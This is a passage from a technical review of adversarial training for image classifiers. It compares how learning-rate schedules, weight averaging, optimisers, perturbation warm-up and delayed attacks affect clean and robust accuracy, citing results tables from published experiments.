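| 64 | 0.05 | 82.4 | 52.5 | 85.4 | 54.9 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 82.5 | 53.6 | 86.1 | 56.6 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 83.3 | 52.2 | 86.2 | 52.9 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 82.2 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 56.1 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 83.4 | 50.7 | 86.3 | 50.2 |
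| 512 | 0.4 | 82.2 | 53.4 | 86.5 | 55.5 |

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 images while keeping the learning rate at 0.1 lowered the Wide ResNet's robust accuracy by 6.4 points and raised its clean accuracy by 0.2 points. Scaling the rate to 0.4 recovered 5.3 points of the lost robust accuracy. Undertraining alone doesn't explain the loss, because it would have lowered clean accuracy too. A learning rate that is low for the batch size seems to favour clean accuracy over robust accuracy, much as a low rate does late in an ordinary run.

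Weight decay has the largest effect of the three. The Wide ResNet's clean accuracy was about 86% at each of the three values in common use, but its AutoAttack accuracy was 46.4% with a weight decay of 0.0001, 48.7% with 0.0002 and 52.2% with 0.0005. With the smaller values, the network learned faster at first but started to overfit earlier. To check whether the learning rate had dropped too late for these faster runs, Pang's group moved the drop up to epoch 40, just before overfitting began. Clean accuracy then matched that of the run with stronger weight decay, but robust accuracy was still lower, so fast early progress is a poor reason to prefer a setting.

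### Why lowering the rate first helps

Each update uses the gradient from a small batch, which only approximates the gradient over the whole training set. At a high learning rate the weights keep overshooting, and accuracy fluctuates from one epoch to the next. Lowering the rate reduces the overshooting and lets the weights settle, which would explain why clean and robust accuracy both rise sharply within a single epoch.

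Theory gives a reason why adversarial training may need a falling rate more than ordinary training does. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analysed a linear model with squared loss and an attacker limited in ℓ2 size. In ordinary training without noise in the targets, a suitable constant rate guarantees steady progress towards the best weights. In the adversarial version no constant rate does. The loss formula suggests why. For an example whose clean prediction is off by r, the worst-case squared error is

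(|r| + δ‖w‖)²

where w is the vector of weights and δ the attacker's limit. In ordinary training, r is zero for every example at the best weights, so the updates vanish and the model stays where it is. Under attack, the term δ‖w‖ remains even when r is zero, so individual examples go on pushing the weights around. Sabelli's model is far simpler than an image classifier, and the result concerns reaching the optimum on the training objective, with no bearing on overfitting.

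### Why it then harms: the minimax-game account

Wang's group explains the later fall by treating adversarial training as a game between the attacker and the trainer (the algorithm that updates the weights). At a learning rate of 0.1 the two are in balance, and the network resists some attacks but can't learn to resist the rest. At a lower rate the trainer can fit finer detail, so the network starts to memorise attacked images it previously got wrong.

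What the network memorises, in this account, are non-robust features. Take a task with two categories, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over clean images. It is robust if the average stays at or above zero when the attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation of each image. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Fine texture that tends to go with cats would be an example. Memorising such features does harm in three steps:

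1. Before the drop, the attack adds cat-like texture to a training photograph of a dog, and the network answers "cat".
2. After the drop, the network learns to answer "dog" for this altered photograph. In the process it learns to treat that cat-like texture as a sign of a dog.
3. At test time the attacker starts from a photograph of a cat. Earlier it would have needed texture from some other category. Now it can add cat-like texture, which is easier to find when starting from a cat, and the network answers "dog".

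The account holds only if attacked training images contain texture from the wrong category. Wang's group tested this by collecting attacked images that the network had misclassified, relabelling each with the network's wrong answer, and continuing ordinary training on them. The network reached more than 55% accuracy on clean test images, including those of cats. With random labels, accuracy dropped to about 10%.

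### Tests of the account

The group next checked whether the network memorises these images only after the learning rate drops. They attacked training images using the network from epoch 60, kept the ones it misclassified, and showed them to later versions of the network. The later versions classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly if the learning rate had not dropped, and most of them if it had.

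A second experiment changed the features directly. Starting from the network at epoch 100, the researchers added small helpful perturbations, which lowered the loss, to the clean training images and trained for ten more epochs. Robust test accuracy fell further as the added features got stronger, but the effect was much weaker when the learning rate stayed high. This is the most persuasive of the tests because the researchers controlled the strength of the features and compared both learning rates.

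Two further tests examined which mistakes the network makes. If the third step above is right, a network that often mistook attacked dogs for cats in training should later mistake attacked cats for dogs in testing. The correlation between these two kinds of error grew after the learning rate dropped and stayed close to zero without a drop. The table of test errors also became more symmetric, with dog-to-cat and cat-to-dog errors closer to equal. This second result is weaker evidence, because the symmetry appeared as soon as the rate dropped, whereas robust overfitting builds up over many epochs. The network could simply favour certain categories at a high learning rate and lose that bias when the weights settle.

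The account also predicts how the fall varies with each player's strength. When the group divided the learning rate by factors from 1 to 20 at epoch 100, larger factors produced a larger fall. When they varied the attack strength instead, the fall grew until ε reached about 10/255, then shrank as ε rose to 20/255. Wei and colleagues stopped at 8/255, so their results show only the growth. Against a very strong attack, the network cannot fit the altered images even at a low learning rate, so it is less able to memorise them.

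### Rival accounts and other datasets

Wang and colleagues are too quick to reject explanations based on label noise or double descent. They argue that these cannot explain why adversarial training overfits when ordinary training hardly does, but in the label-noise account the attack itself creates the noise, so ordinary training has much less of it. In both this account and the game account, a low learning rate lets the network fit attacked images it could not fit before. The network then learns false meanings for fine texture, according to the game account, or becomes too certain about ambiguous images, according to the label-noise account. The game account specifically predicts the reversed pattern of errors, which is so far the best reason to prefer it.

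A low learning rate does little harm if something else prevents memorisation. In the comparison by Wang's group, the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with plain PGD fell from 47.5% at the best checkpoint to 42.3% at the final one. With adversarial weight perturbation, it fell only from 50.1% to 49.9%. So the drop in learning rate makes the loss of robustness possible, but the memorisation that follows is probably the direct cause.

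The value of the learning rate appears to matter more than the act of lowering it. That would explain why Rice's group saw overfitting on SVHN at a rate of 0.01, before they had lowered the learning rate. They also continued training published ImageNet models. The model with the ℓ2 limit barely changed at its existing rate, but its robust accuracy fell heavily after they lowered the rate to 0.001. The learning rate at which overfitting begins must therefore depend on the dataset and the network, and a value measured on CIFAR-10 will not carry over.

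### Weight averaging and smaller drops

Weight averaging offers another way to damp the noise. Alongside the network in training, with weights θ, the researcher keeps a second set φ and updates it after every step:

φ ← 0.999 · φ + 0.001 · θ

With batches of 128 on CIFAR-10, about 63% of the average comes from the last 1,000 updates, or two and a half epochs. Averaging largely cancels out the overshoots of individual updates. It takes almost no extra computation, since the second network is not trained separately.

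But an average over only the last few epochs also overfits as the network does. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), the averaged version of a Wide ResNet was more robust than the network itself, but it too lost robust accuracy after the learning rate changed. Wang's group found the same thing and also tested a smaller drop in the learning rate. All the figures are for a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs. In the cosine and linear schedules here, the learning rate starts to fall at epoch 100 and reaches 0.01 at epoch 150 and 0.001 at epoch 200, covering the same range as step decay.

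| Training | Clean accuracy, best → final (%) | AutoAttack accuracy, best → final (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging, rate divided by 10 | 81.6 → 84.7 | 47.5 → 42.3 |
| Averaging, divided by 10 | 83.5 → 84.9 | 49.9 → 43.8 |
| Averaging, cosine | 82.3 → 85.0 | 50.6 → 44.1 |
| Averaging, linear | 82.2 → 85.0 | 50.7 → 44.6 |
| Averaging, divided by 4 | 83.1 → 85.4 | 50.4 → 47.0 |
| Averaging, divided by 1.5 | 81.9 → 82.4 | 50.8 → 50.6 |
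| Averaging, divided by 1.3 | 81.2 → 81.3 | 50.8 → 50.8 |

Averaging raised the peak by 2.4 points but the final accuracy by only 1.5, so the fall became slightly larger. Dividing the rate by 1.5 or less almost removed the fall and kept the peak about as high as with any other schedule. But the final network's clean accuracy was lower, at 81.3% with the smallest drop in the rate compared with 84.9% with the usual one. Its boundary error was also lower, at 30.5 compared with 41.1, although the two runs differed only in the size of the drop.

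These results seem to contradict Rice's group, who found that small drops and gradual schedules lowered the peak. Averaging probably explains the difference. A plain network needs a large drop to remove the noise, but averaging already removes most of it, so a large drop gives an averaged network little except the capacity to memorise. If so, advice about schedules for plain networks doesn't apply to averaged ones.

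The benefit also varies with the network and the settings. For a Wide ResNet, averaging raised the best AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.7 points, from 51.9% to 52.7%. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* reports that the effect on overfitting depends on the epoch at which averaging starts and on how quickly the average discounts old weights. When these two settings were changed, a published combination of averaging and softened labels no longer reliably prevented overfitting.

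Wang's group also used the averaged network to guide the one being trained. Their method, ReBAT, adds a penalty to the loss when the two networks' predictions differ and uses a small drop in the learning rate. The ResNet-18 had 51.1% AutoAttack accuracy at its best checkpoint and 51.2% at the end. On the Wide ResNet, where averaging alone had helped little, both figures were 54.8%. Accuracy peaked at about epoch 170 instead of 110, and each epoch took 3% longer than in plain training. When they added CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, and trained for 500 epochs instead of 200, final accuracy rose from 50.2% to 51.3%. Robust accuracy can therefore keep improving with longer training, as clean accuracy does in ordinary training, provided the network does not memorise the attacked images.

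Pulling the weights themselves towards the average is riskier. In single-step training, a constant pull of moderate strength destroyed training because it also undid useful changes (*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, 2026). The paper's remedy is to return the weights to the average only when a measurement shows that robustness is failing.

### Optimisers

The optimiser determines how a gradient becomes an update, so the same learning rate can have very different effects under different optimisers. Most adversarial training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients. Adam and its variant AdamW also rescale each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients. Pang's group found that both performed worse than SGD under step decay. A ResNet-18 trained with Adam had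 slightly higher clean accuracy than one trained with SGD (83.2% compared with 82.5%), but its AutoAttack accuracy was 4.5 points lower.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, added two newer methods. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it has roughly equal strength in every direction, which prevents any one direction from growing abruptly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) calculates each gradient at weights shifted in a harmful direction, much as adversarial weight perturbation does. The runs lasted 100 epochs, with the rate divided by ten after one third and again after two thirds of training. These are the results for networks trained with the ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10, where ViT-B is a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches:

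| Network | Optimiser | Clean accuracy, best → final (%) | Robust accuracy, best → final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 78.6 → 82.4 | 45.8 → 41.7 |
| | AdamW | 65.2 → 69.2 | 39.6 → 38.6 |
| | Muon | 78.0 → 85.7 | 43.9 → 43.7 |
| Wide ResNet | SGD | 80.0 → 82.5 | 44.1 → 37.2 |
| | AdamW | 69.9 → 72.4 | 42.5 → 41.4 |
| | Muon | 83.2 → 86.0 | 46.7 → 43.8 |
| | SAM | 80.5 → 81.8 | 46.1 → 46.2 |
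| ViT-B | SGD | 64.7 → 71.6 | 31.0 → 26.2 |
| | AdamW | 17.9 → 17.3 | 12.1 → 12.9 |
| | Muon | 60.7 → 66.3 | 30.4 → 19.9 |
| | SAM | 51.7 → 51.9 | 28.1 → 28.5 |

Yan's group reports that Muon converged faster but did not reliably prevent the late fall in robust accuracy. With Muon, robust accuracy hardly changed on the ResNet-18 but dropped by more than ten points on the transformer. It did not fall on either network with SAM. However, SAM needs two gradient calculations for each update, and its clean accuracy on the transformer was far below SGD's.

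Muon's lead over SGD on the Wide ResNet may be partly due to a weak SGD baseline. The group started its ResNets at a learning rate of 1.0, ten times the usual value for SGD, and Rice had found in tuning that even 0.5 lowers accuracy by several points. The group's SGD-trained Wide ResNet peaked at 44.1%, about eight points below what Pang's and Wang's groups measured under AutoAttack for the same architecture. A fair comparison would tune the rate and schedule separately for each optimiser.

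Yan's group trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against two kinds of perturbation at once, and SGD did best. Its robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit peaked at 22.2%, compared with 19.0% for Muon, though by the end of training it had fallen to 8.4%, slightly below Muon's 9.3%. With SGD, the best checkpoint was about 14 points more accurate than the last one, a much larger difference than the roughly three points between the two optimizers' peaks.

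## Experiments that raise the perturbation size gradually

Perturbation warm-up starts training with the perturbation size ε at or near zero and raises it to its target over a set number of epochs, so the attack is weak at first and early training is almost ordinary. For a standard ResNet-18 at the usual ε of 8/255, warm-up changes final robustness little or not at all. At much larger ε, it can determine whether the network learns anything.

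### Why a large ε slows the start

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at several values of ε. Over the first 2,000 updates, about five epochs with batches of 128, they recorded the size of the gradient, the error on attacked training images and the distance of the weights from their starting values. With a small ε, the gradients were larger, the weights moved faster and the error fell sooner than with a large ε, where the gradients were small and the network stayed near its starting point. Unlike the gradients and distances, the errors are not quite comparable, because each network faced attacks of its own ε and small attacks are easier to resist.

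A model with one weight θ and one training input, x = 1, helps to explain the small gradients. Its loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), so training should make θ negative. An attacker who can shift x by up to ε will raise it when θ is positive and lower it when θ is negative. Close to θ = 0, the slope of the loss is half the shifted value of x:

| ε | Slope just below θ = 0 | Slope just above θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
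| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

Without an attack, the loss has a slope of 0.5 at θ = 0, so training moves θ below zero. At ε = 0.6, the slope below zero is only 0.2, so θ moves less than half as fast. At ε = 1.2, the loss rises in both directions from zero, so the best choice is θ = 0, where the model ignores the input.

Liu's group proved a similar result for linear models with three or more categories. If all the weights are zero, the model gives each of the K categories the same probability, and its loss is log K whatever the attacker does. With any other weights, the worst-case loss can only grow as ε grows. Once ε is large enough, no other weights give a lower worst-case loss than zero weights, so the best model is a constant classifier. The theorem does not extend to deep networks, but their weights usually start close to zero, so they begin training near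 a similar point.

Narrow networks can also get stuck because of dead units. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every image is called dead, and adversarial training favours such units because perturbations do not affect their output. If every unit in a layer dies, no gradient reaches the layers before it, and the layers after it receive the same input for every image. The network then always gives the same answer, as Mądry's smallest networks did.

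Liu and colleagues tested narrow networks on MNIST at ε = 0.4, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Networks with a quarter and an eighth of the usual width failed to converge at constant ε but did well with warm-up. These networks were therefore large enough to represent a robust classifier, but constant-ε training had failed to find one.

A large ε causes a different problem late in training. In the one-weight example, the slope jumps as θ crosses zero, because the worst perturbation switches direction, and the jump is bigger at ε = 1.2 than at 0.6. Liu's group calls this gradient scattering. For smooth networks they proved the bound

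‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ ≤ A·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε·B

where L is the worst-case loss, and A and B limit how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights come together, but the second remains and grows with ε. A tiny update can therefore leave the network facing a very different gradient. Over the last 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, gradients were close to zero in ordinary training and increased with ε. Warm-up can help with the slow start, but it can't remove the scattering at the end, when ε is at full size.

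### Linear and cosine warm-up

Liu and colleagues tested two schedules. For epoch d of a period of D epochs, they are:

linear: ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D

cosine: ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · ½(1 − cos(π·d/D))

Once a schedule reaches the target, ε stays there. On CIFAR-10 the group set ε_min to 0, ε_max to 16/255 and the target to 8/255, so ε reached its target only halfway through a 200-epoch run:

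| Epoch | Linear ε (×1/255) | Cosine ε (×1/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 75 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 onwards | 8.0 | 8.0 |

On MNIST at ε = 0.4, both schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates than constant ε did. They sped up training at low rates and prevented divergence at high ones. Learning-rate warm-up gave no similar benefit.

At the group's standard learning rate, linear warm-up lowered the MNIST error under PGD from 8.6% to 6.7%, and under the gradient-free Square Attack from 19.6% to 17.1%. Square Attack succeeded far more often than PGD, so the PGD figures greatly overstate how robust these networks were.

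The CIFAR-10 results come from the final network after 200 epochs. VGG is an older convolutional network that lacks ResNet's shortcut connections between layers. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any one of five attacks.

| Network | ε during training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Lowest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Constant | 81.4 | 45.0 | 42.7 |
| | Cosine | 81.6 | 46.1 | 43.8 |
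| | Linear | 81.5 | 46.5 | 44.3 |
| VGG | Constant | 71.8 | 43.8 | 41.4 |
| | Cosine | 74.9 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| | Linear | 76.4 | 43.9 | 41.6 |

On the ResNet-18, linear warm-up reduced robust error under PGD from 55.0% to 53.5% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. This 1.5-point drop is much larger than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was about 0.2 points or less. On VGG, clean accuracy rose by 4.7 points and robust accuracy hardly changed, so boundary error grew from 28.0 to 32.5 points. The cosine schedule on VGG was slightly worse under one attack, by less than the variation between runs, although Liu and colleagues describe warm-up as better in every case.

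The group's highest CIFAR-10 accuracies come from a different procedure, which restarts both the learning rate and ε after epochs 100 and 150. It saves the network at the end of each of the three periods and combines the saved networks' predictions. With linear warm-up, the three ResNet-18 models together reached 51.4% accuracy under PGD, 6.4 points above the single network trained at constant ε. But three models trained at constant ε together reached 51.0%, so warm-up contributed only 0.4 points of that gain.

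### Why Pang's group found no gain

Pang and colleagues also tested perturbation warm-up on a ResNet-18, raising ε linearly from zero to 8/255:

| Length of warm-up | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
| 10 epochs | 82.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 |
| 15 epochs | 82.8 | 53.3 | 48.2 |
| 20 epochs | 82.8 | 53.6 | 48.5 |

Clean accuracy was 0.1 to 0.3 points higher with warm-up, and robust accuracy did not improve.

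The choice of checkpoint may explain part of the disagreement with Liu's group. Pang's group reported the best checkpoint of a run that ended ten epochs after the first drop in learning rate. Liu's group reported the network 100 epochs after that drop, by which time robust overfitting is usually severe. Their ResNet-18 trained with constant ε had 45.0% robust accuracy. Dong's group measured 44.9% at the end of a similar run whose best checkpoint had reached 52.6%, so Liu's baseline had probably also fallen well below its peak. If warm-up only reduced this fall, it would improve the final network but not the best checkpoint, which would fit both sets of results.

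Another experiment suggests that the checkpoint isn't the whole explanation, because warm-up did not improve robustness even in runs that apparently did not stop early. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) raised ε linearly from zero over 50 epochs. Pang's group's table of training settings lists Ding's runs as lasting 128 epochs without early stopping. At 8/255, warm-up changed robust accuracy from 46.5% to 46.2% and clean accuracy from 85.1% to 85.6%.

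Liu's and Pang's experiments differ in other ways too. Liu's warm-up lasted 100 epochs and ended just as the learning rate dropped, so the network never trained against the full attack at the high rate. The network was also half the usual width, which may have made it more dependent on warm-up, and its weight decay was twice as strong. Training the same network with each warm-up length and reporting the best and final checkpoints of each run could separate these effects.

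Results from training with few labels also point to a small effect. Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 human labels and used another network's predictions to label the remaining images. Raising ε over 60 epochs increased clean accuracy by 0.6 points and accuracy under twenty-step PGD by 0.4 points, but AutoAttack accuracy stayed at 50.7%. Letting ε overshoot to 10/255 by epoch 70 before returning it to 8/255 raised AutoAttack accuracy by about 0.2 points, little more than the variation between runs.

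### Training at large ε

Ding's group also trained at 16/255 and 24/255, and there the results change:

| Training ε | Warm-up | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust at 8/255 (%) | Robust at 16/255 (%) | Robust at 24/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | No | 85.1 | 46.5 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| | Yes | 85.6 | 46.2 | 12.2 | 1.5 |
| 16/255 | No | 68.9 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 7.0 |
| | Yes | 70.7 | 47.0 | 21.7 | 6.5 |
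| 24/255 | No | 10.9 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| | Yes | 58.4 | 41.1 | 23.8 | 9.7 |

The network trained at a constant 24/255 did little better than guessing, even on clean images. With warm-up, it reached 58.4% clean accuracy and was the most robust of the six at 16/255. But at the full 24/255, its robust accuracy was the same as without warm-up, slightly below the 10% that a classifier would get by always predicting the same class.

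Ding and colleagues explain the failure using each image's margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. They proved that a successful training update raises a lower bound on the margin if ε is below the margin, but only an upper bound if ε is above it, in which case the margin itself may shrink. In a separate run with an ℓ2 limit, they measured the margins of 500 training images after every epoch, and most were close to zero at first. Starting with a small ε therefore keeps the attack closer to the network's current margins. However, training also succeeds with a constant ε of 8/255, which is far above most margins at the start, so we can't use the argument to predict the ε at which warm-up becomes necessary.

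Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found the same kind of failure on MNIST above an ε of about 0.35. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or attack settings made little difference. Their remedy was to train at a moderate ε first and then continue for five epochs at a larger one. They tried this with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

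| Training ε | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust at 8/255 (%) | Robust at 16/255 (%) | Robust at 32/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

Five epochs of training at a perturbation size of 16/255 raised robust accuracy at that size by 14 points and lowered clean accuracy by 12. Going straight to 32/255 raised robust accuracy at that size by 15 points but lowered clean accuracy by 54.

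The starting network had to be robust already, as weights from ordinary training did not help, although *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) tests a gradual schedule for that case. The intermediate values of ε therefore seem to matter more than an initial period of clean training. To investigate why, Shaeiri's group calculated the worst-case loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. From random weights, the loss formed a single valley at small ε but became more irregular as ε grew. From robust weights, it was close to a single valley even at large ε, so gradient steps could follow it down.

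A gradual increase worked for them on MNIST, where adding 0.01 to ε each epoch gave 91% robust accuracy at ε = 0.4, compared with 90% for the two-stage method. On CIFAR-10 they tried several linear and exponential schedules, and each gave either poor robust accuracy or overfitting. Ding's success at 24/255 shows that a gradual increase can work on CIFAR-10, but evidently not with every schedule.

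Large ε also makes robustness easier to overestimate. At ε = 0.5 on MNIST, an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet one of Shaeiri's networks scored 80% under the PGD settings used in training, because it had learned to defeat that weak attack. Its accuracy fell to 30% when PGD took more, smaller steps, and to between 14% and 20% under a version of PGD that follows the gradient instead of its sign. Shaeiri and colleagues found no such drop for their network trained at ε = 0.4, but Liu's Square Attack results at the same ε are a reason for caution.

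Warm-up does not always help when training is unstable at the target ε. In *FrameShield*, a 2025 paper on detecting unusual events in video, training at a constant ε of 1/255 or 2/255 was unstable and gave poor clean accuracy. The paper reports no significant improvement from raising ε linearly from 0.1/255 to 2/255, and its main experiments use 0.5/255.

Even when training succeeds, a large ε greatly reduces clean accuracy. *SORA* (2026) includes CIFAR-10 results for N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds random noise before its attack step. Raising the training ε from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 87.4% to 61.2% and robust accuracy from 66.4% to 29.2%.

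### Vision transformers

Warm-up has a clearer effect on some vision transformers, even at a moderate ε. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained a small transformer called XCiT-N12 on 100 ImageNet categories at ε = 4/255. They measured robust accuracy with the first of AutoAttack's four attacks:

| Length of warm-up | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Boundary error (points) |
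|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5 | 30.5 | 18.0 |
| 5 epochs | 52.0 | 32.9 | 19.2 |
| 10 epochs | 54.6 | 33.8 | 20.8 |
| 20 epochs | 56.1 | 34.9 | 21.2 |
| 30 epochs | 56.1 | 34.5 | 21.6 |

Twenty epochs of warm-up added 7.6 points of clean accuracy and 4.4 points of robust accuracy. Debenedetti's group chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy under FGSM, so the gain does not come from measuring an overfitted final network. Without warm-up, the network trained poorly in the first few epochs, which is consistent with Liu's account of a slow start.

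The group suggests that transformers benefit because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images than ResNets do. A convolutional layer applies the same local filters across the whole image, whereas a transformer has to learn more of this structure from the data. An easier task at the start could help it learn that structure.

Warm-up helped very little at a larger scale. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ten epochs of warm-up raised the AutoAttack accuracy of XCiT-S12 from 28.7% to 29.4%. Milder data augmentation (random changes to the training images) then added 9.4 points, and stronger weight decay added another 3.0. Debenedetti and colleagues had shortened the warm-up because each epoch contained about ten times as many images. XCiT-S12 also has 26 million parameters, compared with 3 million for XCiT-N12, so the smaller gain could come from the larger network or the larger dataset.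 If network size is the reason, the result would match Liu's finding that narrow networks need warm-up most.

Strong data augmentation makes the task harder, so its use in these tests may have made warm-up look more useful than it would otherwise be. With such augmentation, ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, failed to train with or without warm-up. It reached 44.4% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with warm-up, mild augmentation and stronger weight decay. Warm-up may not have been necessary once the other settings had changed.

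### Perturbing the weights instead of the images

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence that strong perturbations do most harm early in training. To make networks that keep working when hardware errors change their weights, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with either random weight noise or SAM's loss-increasing weight shifts. Gradients were smallest in the early epochs, and strong SAM perturbations made them smaller still, so training made little progress.

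The group then raised the perturbation strength from zero during training. With SAM, a quadratic schedule, which rises slowly at first, increased test accuracy from 79.1% to 79.5% under the weakest weight noise and from 53.6% to 60.2% under the strongest. The best final SAM perturbation strength was also higher with a gradual schedule, at 1.0 instead of 0.3. As with ε, a gradual increase helped most when the perturbations were large, although part of the gain may come from tuning the schedule's length as well as its final strength.

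Jacobson and colleagues also found that a constant SAM perturbation interfered with fitting the training data, not only with performance on new images. On the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy with strong noise in the weights was 12.8% after training with the constant perturbation and 51.6% after training with the quadratic schedule. These experiments involved no attacks on images, so they support Liu's explanation only by analogy.

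## Experiments that start with clean images or weaker attacks

Perturbation warm-up weakens the early attack by shrinking ε. Other methods keep ε at its target but leave the attack out at first, run it for fewer steps, or stop it early on some images. These methods can shorten training because the attack accounts for most of the computation. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (Gupta, Dube and Verma, 2020), training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 155 epochs took 2.2 hours with clean images and 14.7 hours with ten-step PGD. In most experiments, leaving out the early attacks reduces robustness little or not at all. The evidence that it improves robustness is weaker, and one way of weakening the attack lowers accuracy under AutoAttack.

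### Attacking a finished network through its earlier checkpoints

Gupta and colleagues first asked whether the attacked images from early epochs are useful. They trained a Wide ResNet with PGD and saved its checkpoints. They then used each checkpoint's gradients to attack test images, and tested the finished network on the altered images.

The finished network classified attacked images made with early checkpoints almost as well as clean images. Images made with later checkpoints reduced its accuracy more, and this effect grew sharply at the first drop in the learning rate. A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. The group concluded that attacked images from early in training have little influence on the final network and may even reduce its accuracy.

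The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The finished network may resist the early attacks because it trained on them. Attacks also tend to be less effective against networks other than the one they were made for. One of the group's robust networks correctly classified 86.7% of images made by attacking a separate, cleanly trained network, compared with 87.9% of clean images. The checkpoint test therefore shows that early and late networks are vulnerable to different perturbations. Researchers have to train a network without the early attacks to find out whether those attacks matter for training.

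### Switching from clean to attacked images

Gupta's group trained Wide ResNets on clean CIFAR-10 images and switched to adversarial training with ten-step PGD at various epochs, with learning-rate drops after epochs 100, 105 and 150. Robust accuracy was almost zero before the switch, then rose much faster than in a network trained adversarially from the start. Networks that switched before the first learning-rate drop ended up slightly better than that network, while those that switched after the drop had lower clean and robust accuracy.

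The rapid rise helps to explain the early learning curves. A new network has to learn to recognise the categories before it can recognise them under attack. It seems to learn much of this from clean training, with a fraction of the computation that adversarial training needs.

The group's rule for choosing the switch uses the training loss on clean images:

1. After each epoch, compare the loss with its average over the previous W epochs.
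2. If the two differ by more than D per cent, continue with clean images.
3. Once the difference is within D per cent, use PGD images for the rest of training.

For example, if D were 5 and the recent average were 0.20, the switch would come when an epoch's loss was between 0.19 and 0.21. The group tuned W and D by experiment. They call the method delayed adversarial training (DAT). In the table of CIFAR-10 results, "stopped early" means training ended after the first learning-rate drop, once the loss on clean test images had levelled off.

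| Network | Training | Hours | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | Attacked from the start | 14.7 | 86.8 | 48.5 |
| | Delayed | 7.8 | 87.9 | 49.7 |
| | From the start, stopped early | 10.9 | 87.1 | 49.2 |
| | Delayed, stopped early | 4.1 | 87.9 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Attacked from the start | 6.8 | 75.2 | 41.0 |
| | Delayed | 3.7 | 74.4 | 41.1 |
| | From the start, stopped early | 5.0 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
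| | Delayed, stopped early | 1.8 | 72.2 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Attacked from the start | 2.5 | 73.8 | 37.0 |
| | Delayed | 1.6 | 72.8 | 40.4 |
| | From the start, stopped early | 1.9 | 71.0 | 40.6 |
| | Delayed, stopped early | 0.9 | 69.9 | 41.1 |

The paper reports a saving of up to a factor of 2.5, and the early-stopped rows give factors between 2.1 and 2.8. The timings imply that the Wide ResNet switched to adversarial training at about epoch 85 and stopped early at about epoch 115, so it reached 53.6% robust accuracy with about 30 epochs of adversarial training.

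The saving in time is better established than any gain in robustness. With early stopping, delaying the attack raised robust accuracy by 4.4 points on the Wide ResNet but changed it by less than a point on the two ResNets. On CIFAR-100, delayed training left robust accuracy unchanged and raised clean accuracy by about two points. It did not reliably reduce robust overfitting. The drop in robust accuracy from training to the end instead of stopping early shrank from 3.6 points to 0.7 on the ResNet-18, but grew from 0.7 to 3.9 on the Wide ResNet.

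The baselines are also weak. The early-stopped ResNet-18 had 40.6% robust accuracy, whereas Rice's and Pang's groups both measured more than 53% for the same architecture under ten-step PGD. The delay might improve a stronger baseline less. Gupta and colleagues tested robustness only with PGD, so their results don't show whether delayed training does as well under AutoAttack.

### Ten epochs of adversarial training after clean training

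Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, delayed the attack much longer. They trained a Wide ResNet on clean images for 200 epochs, then on PGD images from the same dataset for ten more. During those ten, the learning rate started low, rose for a few epochs and then fell quickly. The low initial rate is meant to stop the network from losing what it learned from clean images, and the fast decay leaves it little time to overfit.

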